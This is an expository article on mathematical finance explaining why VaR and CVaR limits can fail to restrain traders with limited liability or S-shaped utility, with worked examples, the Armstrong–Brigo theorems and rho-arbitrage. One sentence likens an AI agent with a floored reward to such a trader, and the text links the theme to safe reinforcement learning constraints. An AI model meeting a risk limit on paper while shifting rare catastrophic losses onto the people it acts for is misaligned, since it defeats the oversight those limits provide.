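# Why tail-risk limits may not restrain optimizers with convex incentives

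## What tail-risk limits and convex incentives are

A tail-risk limit caps either the probability of an agent's worst outcomes or their average severity. Banks set such limits for their traders, regulators set them for banks, and engineers build them into the training of robots and other learning systems. An agent has convex incentives when its own payoff curves upward over some range of outcomes, so that within this range it prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average outcome for certain. This usually happens because the agent shares in success but bears little of a large loss. The rest of the loss falls on the principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. Principals often impose tail-risk limits to stop agents from gambling at their expense, and research in mathematical finance examines when the limits achieve this.

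### Four kinds of limit

Suppose an agent runs a fund for a year, with these possible results in millions of dollars:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 90% |
| Loss of 20 | 7% |
| Loss of 50 | 2% |
| Loss of 200 | 1% |

The average result is a gain of 4.6. Two of the common limits start from a tail level p, the share of worst outcomes that counts as the tail. Take p = 5%. (Practitioners often quote the complement, so "95% VaR" means VaR at p = 5%.)

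Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that the agent exceeds only with probability p. Writing X for the result, with losses negative, Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, define it as

VaR_p(X) = −inf{x : P(X ≤ x) > p}.

We compute the VaR by starting from the worst result and working upward, adding probabilities until the total passes p. The loss of 200 has a probability of 1%, the loss of 50 brings the total to 3%, and the loss of 20 brings it to 10%, so the VaR is 20.

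CVaR, which finance usually calls expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst share p of outcomes:

CVaR_p(X) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ VaR_q(X) dq.

The worst 5% here consists of the 1% at 200, the 2% at 50, and 2 of the 7 percentage points at 20. That gives (0.01 × 200 + 0.02 × 50 + 0.02 × 20) / 0.05 = 68. The last row has to be split because averaging every outcome at least as bad as the VaR can include too many outcomes when many share the same value, as *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) showed. Here, that average would cover 10% of outcomes and give 44.

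A chance constraint requires that a stated bad event have at most a given probability. If the event is a loss above 30, its probability in the table is 3%, so the agent passes when the allowance is 5% and fails when it is 2%. A VaR limit is a chance constraint in different notation: VaR_p(X) ≤ d holds exactly when P(loss > d) ≤ p. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the loss is usually a sum of costs over an episode, meaning one run of the task. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write the constraint as

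P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is a factor below one that discounts later costs, and δ is the allowed probability of violation.

The cap d on summed costs is a safety budget, the term *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses for the total harm an agent may incur over an episode. A designer can impose it on average, E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d, or with certainty, so that Σ cₜ ≤ d in every episode. If each loss in the table is the total cost of an episode, and the gain is a cost of zero, the average cost is 4.4 and an average budget of 5 is enough. A budget that holds with certainty would have to be 200. *Sauté RL* gives aircraft landings as an example of when to require certainty, since a 99% chance of landing safely may not be good enough.

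The limits differ most in how they respond to the size of the worst loss. Suppose it grows from 200 to 2,000 while its probability stays at 1%:

| Quantity under the limit | Worst loss 200 | Worst loss 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at p = 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of a loss above 30 | 3% | 3% |
| CVaR at p = 5% | 68 | 428 |
| Average cost | 4.4 | 22.4 |
| Largest cost | 200 | 2,000 |

Under a VaR limit or a chance constraint, an agent that has made a disaster rare enough has no further reason to keep it small. A limit on average cost does take size into account, but a 1% chance of a cost of 440, with no cost otherwise, also averages 4.4. Lu and Yi therefore warn that average-cost limits may fail to control rare, very costly runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within such a limit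 and still take isolated unsafe actions.

### Why CVaR came to be preferred to VaR

Sensitivity to the size of extreme losses is one argument for CVaR. The other is coherence. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible risk measure ρ should have, and called a measure coherent if it has them all:

- A position that never does worse than another has no higher risk.
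- The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number: ρ(hX) = hρ(X).
- Adding a sure amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount.

VaR lacks the second property. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, with two independent bonds that each have a 3% chance of a default costing 100. At p = 5%, the VaR of either bond alone is zero, because the chance of default is below 5%. The chance that at least one bond defaults is 5.9%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, and by this measure diversifying increases risk. CVaR is 60 for each bond and about 102 for the pair, which is below the individual bonds' sum of 120.

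Bank regulators took up both arguments after the financial crisis of 2008. The Basel Committee, which sets common capital standards for banks, proposed moving from VaR to CVaR in a consultation titled *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). The second consultation, with the same title (2013), settled on replacing VaR at p = 1% with CVaR at p = 2.5%, which the Committee expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk. The Committee wrote that VaR could not capture tail risk, and that the old ten-day VaR calculation had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

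The new rules still use VaR for backtesting, the comparison of forecast losses with actual ones, according to *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026). Banks have been slow to take up the option of calculating CVaR with their own models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that BMO and UBS had chosen the regulators' standardised approach instead. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, found that temporary relief granted in June had done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe.

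Coherence ensures that risk figures for different positions fit together sensibly, but it doesn't guarantee how an agent who wants to take a large risk will behave when the risk figure is capped. That behavior depends on the agent's own payoff. The Committee's remark about incentives comes closer to this problem, though the Committee still proposed a better measure as the remedy.

### Limited liability and S-shaped utility

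Economists describe an agent's taste for risk with a utility function u, which gives each outcome a value. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average of those values weighted by probability. If u is concave (bending downward), the agent prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff. If u is convex (bending upward), the agent prefers the gamble, and if u is a straight line, the agent is indifferent between the two.

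Limited liability gives an agent a convex function even if the agent doesn't enjoy risk. The agent's own loss is capped, however much others lose. In the simplest case, u(x) = max(x, 0), which is flat for losses and rises linearly for gains. The upward bend at zero is enough to make gambling attractive.

A trader at a bank receives a tenth of any profit as a bonus, pays nothing toward a loss, and can choose between two strategies. The safe one earns 5 million for certain. The gamble earns 10 million with probability 99% and loses 490 million with disaster probability a = 1%. Both average 5 million before the bonus. The safe strategy pays the trader 0.5 million, while the gamble pays 1 million 99 times in 100, or 0.99 million on average. The bank keeps 4.5 million from the safe strategy and an average of 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 490 = 4.01 million from the gamble. The trader's expected gain from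 choosing the gamble, 0.49 million, therefore equals the bank's expected loss. A bank that dislikes risk would object more strongly, because the gamble also carries a 1% chance of losing 490 million.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, point out that a trader's incentives depend on the trader's own pay rather than the bank's accounts. A trader who brings down a bank personally loses a job and perhaps a reputation, so risking an enormous loss can be rational for the trader even when it looks reckless for the bank. Shareholders have limited liability too, which gives the bank a similar incentive to risk losses that it cannot pay and others would bear. An AI agent whose reward for a task cannot fall below some minimum has a payoff of the same shape.

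Psychology supplies a second route to convexity. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks over losses. The corresponding utility function is S-shaped, concave over gains and convex over losses, and its usual formula is

u(x) = x^g for gains, and u(x) = −k(−x)^g for losses,

with g between 0 and 1 and k positive. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median exponent g of 0.88 and a median k of 2.25. The factor k makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. The exponent makes each further unit of loss hurt less than the one before, so a loss ten times as large feels only about 7.6 times as bad. With these values a sure loss of 100 has a utility of −129, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected utility of −98, and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 has −75.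 The average loss is 100 each time, and the agent likes it better the more it is packed into a rare disaster.

Armstrong and Brigo call an agent risk-seeking in the left tail if, beyond some level of loss, its utility satisfies u(x) > −c|x|^η for some positive c and some η between 0 and 1. This means the agent's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. Any agent with limited liability meets this condition, because its utility stops falling once losses pass the limit.

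The experimental evidence is weaker for rare disasters than the formula suggests. The students gambled over sums of up to 400 dollars. When the probability of loss was at least 50%, 87% of their choices were risk-seeking, but when it was 10% or less, 80% were risk-averse. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which counteracts the risk-seeking that the curve predicts. An optimizer that calculates with the true probabilities lacks this tendency. Limited liability is therefore the stronger reason to expect trouble from gambles with a 1% chance of ruin, and it requires no theory of how people feel about losses.

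### The agent's problem and three tests of a limit

With a budget C and a risk limit L, the agent's problem is to

maximise E[u(X)], subject to price(X) ≤ C and ρ(X) ≤ L,

where X ranges over the positions on offer and ρ is VaR, CVaR or another measure. This is in essence the problem that Armstrong and Brigo study for traders. Researchers on safe reinforcement learning pose a close relative of it: *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, has an agent maximise expected reward while a measure such as CVaR, applied to its accumulated costs, stays below a cap. The utility u belongs to the agent. The principal chooses ρ and L, and the principal's interests enter the problem only through that choice.

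Three questions about a limit are therefore easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent obeys it, which means checking that ρ(X) ≤ L. The second is whether the limit lowers the best expected payoff the agent can reach, which requires solving the agent's problem with and without the limit. A limit that does not lower that payoff is ineffective, and Armstrong and Brigo proved that CVaR limits are ineffective against tail-risk-seeking agents in many standard market models. The third is whether the limit protects the principal. To answer it, Armstrong and Brigo evaluate the agent's chosen position with a separate, concave utility function that represents the risk manager, the whole business or society.

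The answers can differ, as they do for the trader's gamble. Suppose the bank forbids any position with a positive VaR at p = 5%. The disaster's 1% probability is below this tail level, so the gamble's VaR is −10 million, a gain. The trader obeys the limit, still expects a bonus of 0.99 million, and leaves the bank as exposed as before.

A CVaR limit does better here. The gamble has a CVaR of 90 million. If the bank sets the limit at 50 million and lets the trader mix the two strategies in any proportion, the trader can put at most about 58% into the gamble. The trader's expected bonus falls to 0.78 million, and the bank's average rises from 4.01 to 4.22 million, still short of the 4.5 million it would earn from the safe strategy. The limit protects the bank only partly, even though the trader in this example cannot enlarge the gamble or design a new one.

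A limit can also constrain the agent yet leave the principal worse off in a disaster. Armstrong and Brigo describe earlier work on investors with ordinary concave utility, which found that when a large loss occurs, it is larger under a VaR limit than without one. To meet the limit, the investor reduces losses in some market conditions but accepts bigger losses where protection costs most, which is where the investor was already doing worst.

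## How a trader can meet a CVaR limit while risking unlimited losses

The CVaR limit in the bank example reduced the trader's expected bonus partly because the trader could not alter the gamble, which had a fixed 1% chance of disaster. A derivatives trader can control the size and probability of a loss by buying and selling options, and can make the loss both larger and rarer without changing the CVaR. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *Risk managing tail-risk seekers*, used this control to prove that CVaR limits are ineffective against tail-risk-seeking traders in a variety of market models.

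### The market and the theorem

The theorem concerns a complete market, in which traders can buy or sell any payoff that depends on which scenario has occurred by the end of the period. P gives the actual probability of each scenario. Q gives the price, ignoring interest, of a contract that pays 1 in that scenario and nothing otherwise. The Q prices add up to 1, because someone who holds one contract for every scenario is certain to receive 1. Economists call these prices risk-neutral probabilities because they look like probabilities.

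The pricing density, dQ/dP, is the ratio of a scenario's pricing probability to its actual probability. If a crash has a probability of 1% and a contract paying 1 in a crash costs 0.03, the density in the crash is 3, and buyers of crash cover pay three times its fair value. The density averages 1 when weighted by the actual probabilities, so if payoffs in some scenarios cost more than their fair value, payoffs in others must cost less. At zero interest, the price of any payoff X is the average of X × dQ/dP, weighted the same way.

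*Optimizing S-shaped utility and risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2018) assumes that the trader and the risk manager agree on P. The CVaR figure the risk manager sees is correct, and nobody hides a position or miscalculates a probability.

The theorem has three conditions:

- No single scenario has a positive probability of its own, so the trader can pick out an event of any probability, however small.
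- The density dQ/dP is unbounded. Whatever number one names, there is some event of positive probability on which the density exceeds it.
- The trader is risk-seeking in the left tail, so that u(x) > −c|x|^η for large losses, with η below 1.

Write C for the trader's budget and L for the lowest permitted average of the worst share p of outcomes. L is a floor on results, so L = −10 allows a CVaR of at most 10. Then for any C and L,

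sup{E[u(X)] : price(X) ≤ C, CVaR_p(X) ≤ −L} = sup{E[u(X)] : price(X) ≤ C} = sup u.

"Sup" stands for supremum, the level that the trader can get arbitrarily close to but may not reach. The last term, sup u, is the least upper bound of the utility function, which is infinite if utility rises without bound as gains grow. A model in which a trader can expect unlimited utility on a fixed budget is an idealization, with or without a risk limit. The theorem shows that imposing the risk limit does not remove this problem.

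### The proof

The proof first simplifies the choice of payoff. Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and a contract that pays 1 in the slump costs 0.60, while one that pays 1 in the boom costs 0.40. A position that gains 10 in the slump and loses 5 in the boom costs 6 − 2 = 4. If the trader swaps the two results, so that the position loses 5 in the slump and gains 10 in the boom, it costs −3 + 4 = 1. The swap saves 3 without changing the expected utility or the CVaR, because the probabilities of gaining 10 and losing 5 stay the same.

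The same argument works for any number of scenarios. The trader should always put the worst results in the scenarios where payoffs are most expensive. We can therefore rank scenarios by a number x between 0 and 1, from most expensive to cheapest, and consider only payoffs that increase with x. Let q(x) be the value of the density dQ/dP at rank x. It falls as x rises, and because dQ/dP is unbounded, q(x) goes to infinity as x goes to zero.

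Armstrong and Brigo then use a payoff with just two values. The trader receives k₂, a large loss, when x is below a, and k₁, a modest gain, the rest of the time. This is a form of digital option, a contract whose payoff jumps between two fixed amounts depending on whether an event occurs. The disaster probability a is smaller than the tail level p, so the worst share p of outcomes contains the whole disaster together with some of the ordinary gains. Setting the average of that share equal to L gives

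(a k₂ + (p − a)k₁)/p = L, and so k₂ = (pL − (p − a)k₁)/a.

With this choice of k₂, the position meets the limit exactly for every a. As a goes to zero, the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/a.

The budget comes next. Write m for the average of q(x) over the disaster, which is the multiple of fair value that buyers pay for disaster cover. The formula for k₂ implies that k₁ − k₂ = p(k₁ − L)/a. A contract paying 1 in the disaster costs ma, so at zero interest the whole position costs

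k₁ − (k₁ − k₂)ma = k₁ − p(k₁ − L)m.

As a shrinks, the disaster is confined to increasingly expensive market states, and m grows without bound. If k₁ is above L, the price of the position eventually falls below any budget, even a negative one, so a trader who starts in debt can use the position to pay off the debt.

It remains to check the utility, which is (1 − a)u(k₁) + a u(k₂). The first term tends to u(k₁). For the second, once k₂ is far enough into the left tail,

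a u(k₂) > −ca|k₂|^η, which is roughly −c a^(1−η) (p(k₁ − L))^η.

Since η is below 1, the power of a is positive and the expression goes to zero. The disaster's probability falls faster than its pain grows, so in the limit the trader ignores it. The trader's expected utility can therefore get as close as desired to u(k₁) and, since k₁ can be arbitrarily large, to sup u.

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) sketches the same proof by comparing the loss the budget requires with the loss the CVaR limit permits. To pay for a given gain, the trader has to accept a loss of order 1/(a q(a)), while the limit permits a loss of order 1/a. As q(a) grows, the required loss becomes tiny relative to the permitted one, so the trader can satisfy both conditions.

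### A numerical example

This example uses p = 1%, L = −10 and k₁ = 1, with amounts in millions of dollars. The trader has square-root utility, with u(x) = √x for gains and −√(−x) for losses. The last column gives the average squared loss, a simple measure of how a principal who dislikes large losses might view the position.

| Disaster probability a | Loss in the disaster | CVaR at p = 1% | Average payoff | Trader's expected utility | Average squared loss |
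|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 109 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.9886 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1,099 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.9966 | 121 |
| 0.0001% | 109,999 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.9997 | 12,100 |

In the second row, for instance, the loss is (0.1 + 0.0099)/0.0001 = 1,099, and the expected utility is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × √1,099. In the last row, the expected utility is almost 1, the utility of a guaranteed gain of 1. The possible loss has grown to 110 billion dollars, but the CVaR is the same as in the other rows.

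The average payoff is also the same in every row, at 0.89. A principal who cared only about averages would be indifferent between the rows, and would even welcome the position because it makes money on average. The larger losses matter only to someone who considers a loss of 109,999 more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1,099. Most banks and their regulators do, because a large enough loss makes a bank fail.

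How quickly the trader's utility approaches its ceiling depends on η. Dividing a by 100 divides the pain of the disaster by 10 with a square root, but by only 1.7 with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Under those estimates, expected utility is 0.893 in the second row and 0.939 in the third, and the disaster probability has to fall to about 3 in 10 trillion before the disaster lowers expected utility by less than 0.01. A trader with limited liability already has an expected payoff of 0.9999 in the second row. The theorem covers all three traders, but it matters much more in practice for the one with limited liability.

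### How overpriced disaster cover finances the gamble

The trader can build this position from a riskless bond that pays 1 and a batch of contracts, each of which requires the trader to pay 1 in the disaster. In the second row, the trader sells 1,100 contracts, so the loss in the disaster is 1,099 after the bond pays out. The fair value of the contracts, meaning the average amount the trader will have to pay on them, is 1,100 × 0.0001 = 0.11. In the third row, the trader sells 110,000 contracts, but each is a hundred times less likely to pay, so their fair value is again 0.11.

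This is no coincidence. For positions of this kind,

CVaR = (fair value of the cover sold)/p − k₁.

With p and k₁ fixed, a limit of 10 therefore caps the fair value of the cover at 0.11, but the trader can still choose whether to sell a little cover against a fairly likely event or a lot against a very unlikely one. The trader's income depends on the selling price, which is the fair value times the multiple m, so the best choice is to sell cover against the rarest disasters, where m is highest.

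At zero interest the bond costs 1. A trader with no money to start with must therefore collect 1 for cover worth 0.11, and buyers have to pay 1/0.11, or about 9.1 times fair value. The required multiple is k₁/(p(k₁ − L)) in general, and it does not depend on a. Turning the formula around gives the largest gain that a trader can finance at zero cost with a gamble of this shape:

| Price of disaster cover, as a multiple of fair value | Largest gain k₁ at zero cost |
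|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 9.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 91 | 100 |
| 100 or more | no maximum |

If buyers pay only fair value, the CVaR limit works well against this gamble. It holds the trader's gain to 0.10, and making the disaster rarer does not help the trader. Any gain above 0.10 comes from buyers overpaying. People do pay more than fair value for cover against crashes, as they do for fire insurance, because the money arrives when they need it most. The trader in the theorem sells them this insurance, uses the premium to buy a sure gain, and leaves the bank to pay any claims.

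The last row of the table marks a threshold at 1/p, which is 100 for p = 1% and 40 for the Basel Committee's 2.5%. Armstrong and Brigo later proved that, in a complete market, a CVaR limit is ineffective against a trader with limited liability exactly when dQ/dP reaches 1/p with positive probability. The density therefore doesn't need to be unbounded for the limit to fail against such a trader.

### The Black–Scholes market

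The Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model for pricing options, takes the logarithm of a stock's price at the end of the period to be normally distributed. Under P the stock grows at its true expected rate μ, and under Q, the measure used to price options, it grows at the riskless rate r. The two distributions of the log price are therefore bell curves of the same width with different centres. If μ is above r, Q's curve is centred lower, so the ratio of Q's density to P's grows without limit as the final stock price falls toward zero. Armstrong and Brigo conclude that a tail-risk-seeking investor in this market can reach any expected utility below sup u with a bond and a digital option, whatever the CVaR limit.

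We can work out how favorable the market must be for the numerical example. Let S be the stock's Sharpe ratio over the period, which is its expected return above the riskless rate divided by its volatility: S = (μ − r)√T/σ for a period of length T. The density at rank x is

q(x) = exp(−S²/2 − S Φ⁻¹(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding this up from 0 to a gives the price of a contract that pays 1 in the disaster, Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + S). The trader needs this price to be 1/1,100 when a is 0.01%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.0001) = −3.719 and Φ⁻¹(1/1,100) = −3.118, the Sharpe ratio has to be 0.60. For a = 0.0001% the two figures are −4.753 and −4.286, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.47 is enough.

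If a stock has an expected return of 9% a year and a volatility of 15%, and the riskless rate is zero, then S = 0.60 over one year. The disaster with a probability of 0.01% is a fall of more than about 38% within the year. If the trader switches to the disaster with a probability of 0.0001%, buyers pay 16.4 times fair value. The position used to cost nothing, but now pays the trader 0.80 at the outset, on top of the later gain of 1 that the trader almost always receives.

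The strategy works with any Sharpe ratio above zero, but a smaller ratio requires a rarer disaster. If μ is below r, the scenarios that are expensive to insure are those in which the stock soars, so the trader sells insurance against a boom. The theorem's condition fails only when μ equals r, because the density is then 1 everywhere.

However, the disaster may have to be extremely improbable before this works. Suppose the stock's expected return is 6 percentage points above the riskless rate, with the same volatility, so that S is 0.4 over a year. To gain 1 at zero cost, the trader needs a disaster with a probability of about 1 in 66 million and a loss of about 7 million times the gain. Over ten trading days, S is only 0.08, and the disaster probability has to be below 1 in 10^168. No bank could sell such a contract, and no one could identify the event it covered. So within Black–Scholes,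 the result has some practical meaning over a year or more, but hardly any over the short horizons banks use for trading risk.

For a real trader to exploit a CVaR limit over a few weeks, buyers would have to overpay for crash protection by much more than Black–Scholes implies. Whether they do depends on actual option prices. Armstrong writes in *How to make a million* that the two researchers have not tried the strategies, which would probably be difficult to carry out in practice. He adds that regulation shouldn't have to rely on those difficulties alone.

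### Why a VaR limit is weaker still

At the same tail level, a position's CVaR is never below its VaR. Any position that meets a CVaR limit of 10 therefore meets a VaR limit of 10, so the theorem also holds for VaR limits. In the numerical example, the VaR is −1 in every row, which represents a gain.

Under a VaR limit, though, the trader doesn't need buyers to overpay. If disaster cover sells at its fair value and a = 0.01%, the trader can sell 10,000 contracts for a total of 1 and buy the bond. The position costs nothing, gains 1 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise loses 9,999. Its VaR is still −1, while its CVaR is 99, nearly ten times the limit. Since VaR doesn't depend on the size of a loss this rare, the trader can sell as many contracts as it takes to finance any gain.

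Researchers knew this about VaR well before the theorem. *Life after VaR* (Boyle, Hardy and Vorst, 2005) showed that a trader with no initial funds can make 1 million dollars in seven days, with a probability above 99%, while staying within a VaR limit. The trader does this with ordinary options, mainly by selling very large numbers of puts that pay only if the market falls a long way. The paper suggested CVaR as a way to curtail such risk-taking. CVaR does help against this kind of trade, but Armstrong and Brigo's result shows that it stops helping when the trader is tail-risk-seeking and can find a disaster that others will overpay to insure.

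An ordinary corporate bond is enough to separate the two measures. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, consider a bond that returns g more than the riskless rate unless the issuer defaults, in which case it returns ℓ less. If the default probability a is below p, then

VaR = −g and CVaR = (aℓ − (p − a)g)/p.

Suppose that, for every 100 borrowed and invested, g is 2, ℓ is 60 and a is 0.5%, with p = 1%. The VaR is −2, so each further 100 lowers the measured risk, and an investor who maximizes the expected return can borrow without limit. The CVaR is 29, so a CVaR limit caps the borrowing. The CVaR would turn negative only if the bond offered an extra return of more than 60, which no ordinary bond does. A trader can therefore build enormous exposure under a VaR limit using existing securities, but evading a CVaR limit takes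 a payoff designed for the purpose or an exceptionally generous price.

### What the result assumes

The proof lets the loss grow without bound. In the last row of the example, the trader owes 109,999 if the disaster comes, and the buyers have paid as though they were sure to receive it. Real buyers would offer less for the cover if they doubted that the bank could pay. Anything that caps the loss also limits how rare the disasters in the sequence can become, and the CVaR limit may then restrain the trader to some extent.

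The density dQ/dP has to be unbounded, or at least very large somewhere. Armstrong and Brigo expect this in any realistic model because, over a short enough time, most continuous-time models of prices look like two normal distributions with different centres, as in Black–Scholes. But the calculation for ten trading days shows that an unbounded density can guarantee very little if its large values occur only on events of negligible probability.

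Traders must also be able to buy and sell any payoff, in any quantity, without moving its price. In the example, the trader sells a hundred times as many contracts in the third row as in the second, each tied to a much less likely event, and still finds buyers at the model's price. Armstrong and Brigo call the complete market an idealization and expect that in practice the "infinitely bad" outcomes for the risk manager would be only very bad. They leave it to anyone who relies on CVaR limits to explain which features of real markets make the limits work.

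A result by Baggiani and colleagues shows why this assumption matters. They study traders with S-shaped utility in markets with a finite number of assets. If the exponent for losses is larger than the exponent for gains, say 0.8 against 0.5, they prove that the trader's problem has a proper solution in every such market that is free of arbitrage (riskless profit at no cost), even without a risk limit. Yet this trader is risk-seeking in the left tail by Armstrong and Brigo's definition, and in a complete market can approach unlimited utility. The two results are compatible because the traders have different options. With a fixed list of assets, a trader who wants a bigger gain must enlarge a gamble whose probabilities stay the same, and the pain of the loss eventually outweighs the pleasure of the gain. In a complete market the trader can also make the loss rarer, which can always offset the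 pain of a larger loss when the exponent for losses is below 1.

Finally, the limit applies only to the distribution of final wealth, as seen at the start. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) showed that a limit the risk manager checks throughout trading can work differently. Measuring CVaR over a shorter period than the trader's horizon is not enough to restrain the trader. If the trader cares about wealth in a year and the bank measures CVaR over ten days, the trader can buy options that expire in ten days and keep the proceeds in bonds for the rest of the year.

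## Which risk limits fail when positions can be scaled up

A trader who wants to evade a CVaR limit with a digital option needs a market that will sell almost any payoff, because each step of the strategy makes the disastrous loss larger and less likely. Most traders can only choose how many of each existing contract to hold. Armstrong and Brigo later studied such markets, along with other coherent risk measures, and found that holding more of the same position can be enough to evade the limit.

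### Rho-arbitrage

An ordinary arbitrage is a position that costs nothing, cannot lose money and may make some. A rho-arbitrage can lose money, but the measure ρ shows no risk in it. Formally, a position X is a rho-arbitrage if

price(X) ≤ 0, ρ(X) ≤ 0 and P(X > 0) > 0.

Suppose a disaster has a probability a of 0.01%, and buyers pay 0.01 for a contract that pays 1 if it happens, which is 100 times fair value. A trader sells 100 of these contracts for a total of 1 and puts the money in a riskless bond at zero interest. The position costs nothing, gains 1 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise loses 99. With p = 1%, the tail contains the disaster and 0.99 percentage points of gains, so

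CVaR = (0.0001 × 99 − 0.0099 × 1)/0.01 = 0.

The trader can now hold more units of the same position. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Units held | Gain | Loss in the disaster | CVaR at p = 1% | Expected payoff with limited liability | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 99.99 | 9,801 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 0 | 9,999 | 98 million |

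The disaster probability is 0.01% in every row. Only the size of the position changes, and the CVaR does not respond to it.

Armstrong and Brigo call a risk limit ineffective if a risk-neutral trader with limited liability, whose utility is max(x, 0), can still reach unlimited expected utility on any budget. This trader is the worst case for a risk manager, because any conventional or S-shaped utility function lies below some multiple of max(x, 0) plus a constant. They proved that a limit on a coherent risk measure ρ is ineffective exactly when the market contains a rho-arbitrage.

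The proof is short. Let X be a rho-arbitrage, and let Y be any position that meets the limit. If the trader adds λ units of X, then

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(λX) = ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The first step uses the rule that combining two positions never adds to their total risk, and the second uses positive homogeneity, the rule that λ times the position has λ times the risk. The last step holds because ρ(X) is zero or negative. The same argument shows that the price does not rise. The trader can therefore add any number of units without breaking the limit or the budget, and the expected payoff grows without bound because X sometimes gains. (A trader who starts in debt also needs X to have a strictly negative price or risk, as it does outside borderline cases like the one in the table.)

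For the converse, suppose a cap of K is ineffective. Then even a trader with a budget of −K can find a position Z with ρ(Z) ≤ K that sometimes gains. Adding K in cash raises the price and lowers the risk by K, so both are at most zero and Z + K is a rho-arbitrage.

Scaling up a position also raises expected utility for many traders who care about their losses. If utility rises as x^0.88 for gains and falls as (−x)^0.5 for losses, holding λ units multiplies the utility from gains by λ^0.88 but the disutility from losses by only λ^0.5, so gains outweigh losses once λ is large enough. When the two exponents are equal, as in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, scaling multiplies expected utility by λ^0.88. With those estimates, one unit in the example has an expected utility of 0.987, so a trader would much prefer a thousand units to one. When the exponent for losses is larger, scaling up eventually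 lowers expected utility, which is why Baggiani and colleagues found a proper solution in that case.

### Why positive homogeneity causes the failure

Under a positively homogeneous measure, risk scales in proportion to position size, so a risk that is zero or negative for one unit can't become positive for a million. A measure that accepts one unit must therefore accept a million. In the example, each extra unit adds a loss of 99 to the tail and enough gains to cancel it. CVaR nets the two even though they occur in different scenarios.

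An agent doesn't need convex incentives to exploit this. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2021) considers an investor who bears every loss in full and maximizes expected return under a risk limit. The CVaR of any risky position is strictly greater than its average loss, −E[X], so a risky position with a CVaR of zero or less must have a positive average payoff. In the example, the average payoff is 0.99 per unit, so the investor always wants more units and no best portfolio exists, which makes the problem ill-posed. In the worst version, which Herdegen and Khan call strong ρ-arbitrage, the investor can raise the expected return toward infinity while the measured risk falls toward minus infinity.

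Classical portfolio selection, which measures risk by variance, avoids this problem. Standard deviation is also positively homogeneous, but it is above zero for every risky position, so a cap on it always limits the position's size. Expected gains lower CVaR but not standard deviation. Its disadvantage is that it penalizes an unexpectedly large gain as heavily as an equally large loss.

Switching to another coherent measure does not solve the problem either. Herdegen and Khan proved that for every coherent measure except the worst-case measure, which equals the largest possible loss, some market without ordinary arbitrage contains a strong rho-arbitrage. If another measure is lower than the worst-case measure for some position, we can add just enough cash to make the position's measured risk negative while a loss is still possible. An asset that offers this payoff at zero cost is a strong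 rho-arbitrage. A limit on the worst-case measure would avoid the problem, but it would also forbid most ordinary business.

### How generous the market has to be

The theorem turns a question about traders into one about prices: does the market offer a rho-arbitrage? When asset returns follow normal distributions, the answer depends on a single number. A normally distributed position with mean μ and standard deviation σ has

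CVaR_p = σE(p) − μ, with E(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution function. If the trader borrows the purchase price, the position costs nothing, and μ is the expected return above the riskless rate. The CVaR is then zero or less when μ/σ is at least E(p). The highest ratio on offer is the slope of the capital allocation line, which plots expected return against standard deviation for mixtures of the riskless asset and the best risky portfolio. This slope is the market's highest Sharpe ratio.

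| Tail level p | Slope at which a CVaR limit fails | Slope at which a VaR limit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.665 | 2.326 |
| 2.5% | 2.338 | 1.960 |
| 5% | 2.063 | 1.645 |

Armstrong and Brigo consider a slope of 2.665 unrealistic for horizons of a year or less. The stock in the earlier Black–Scholes example had a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 over one year and would need about 20 years to reach 2.665. Herdegen and Khan calculate that in a market with a slope of 2.5, CVaR limits fail at tail levels of about 1.6% and above, including the Basel Committee's 2.5%. Few markets have a slope close to 2.5, so a CVaR limit should restrain a trader who can buy only assets with roughly normal returns.

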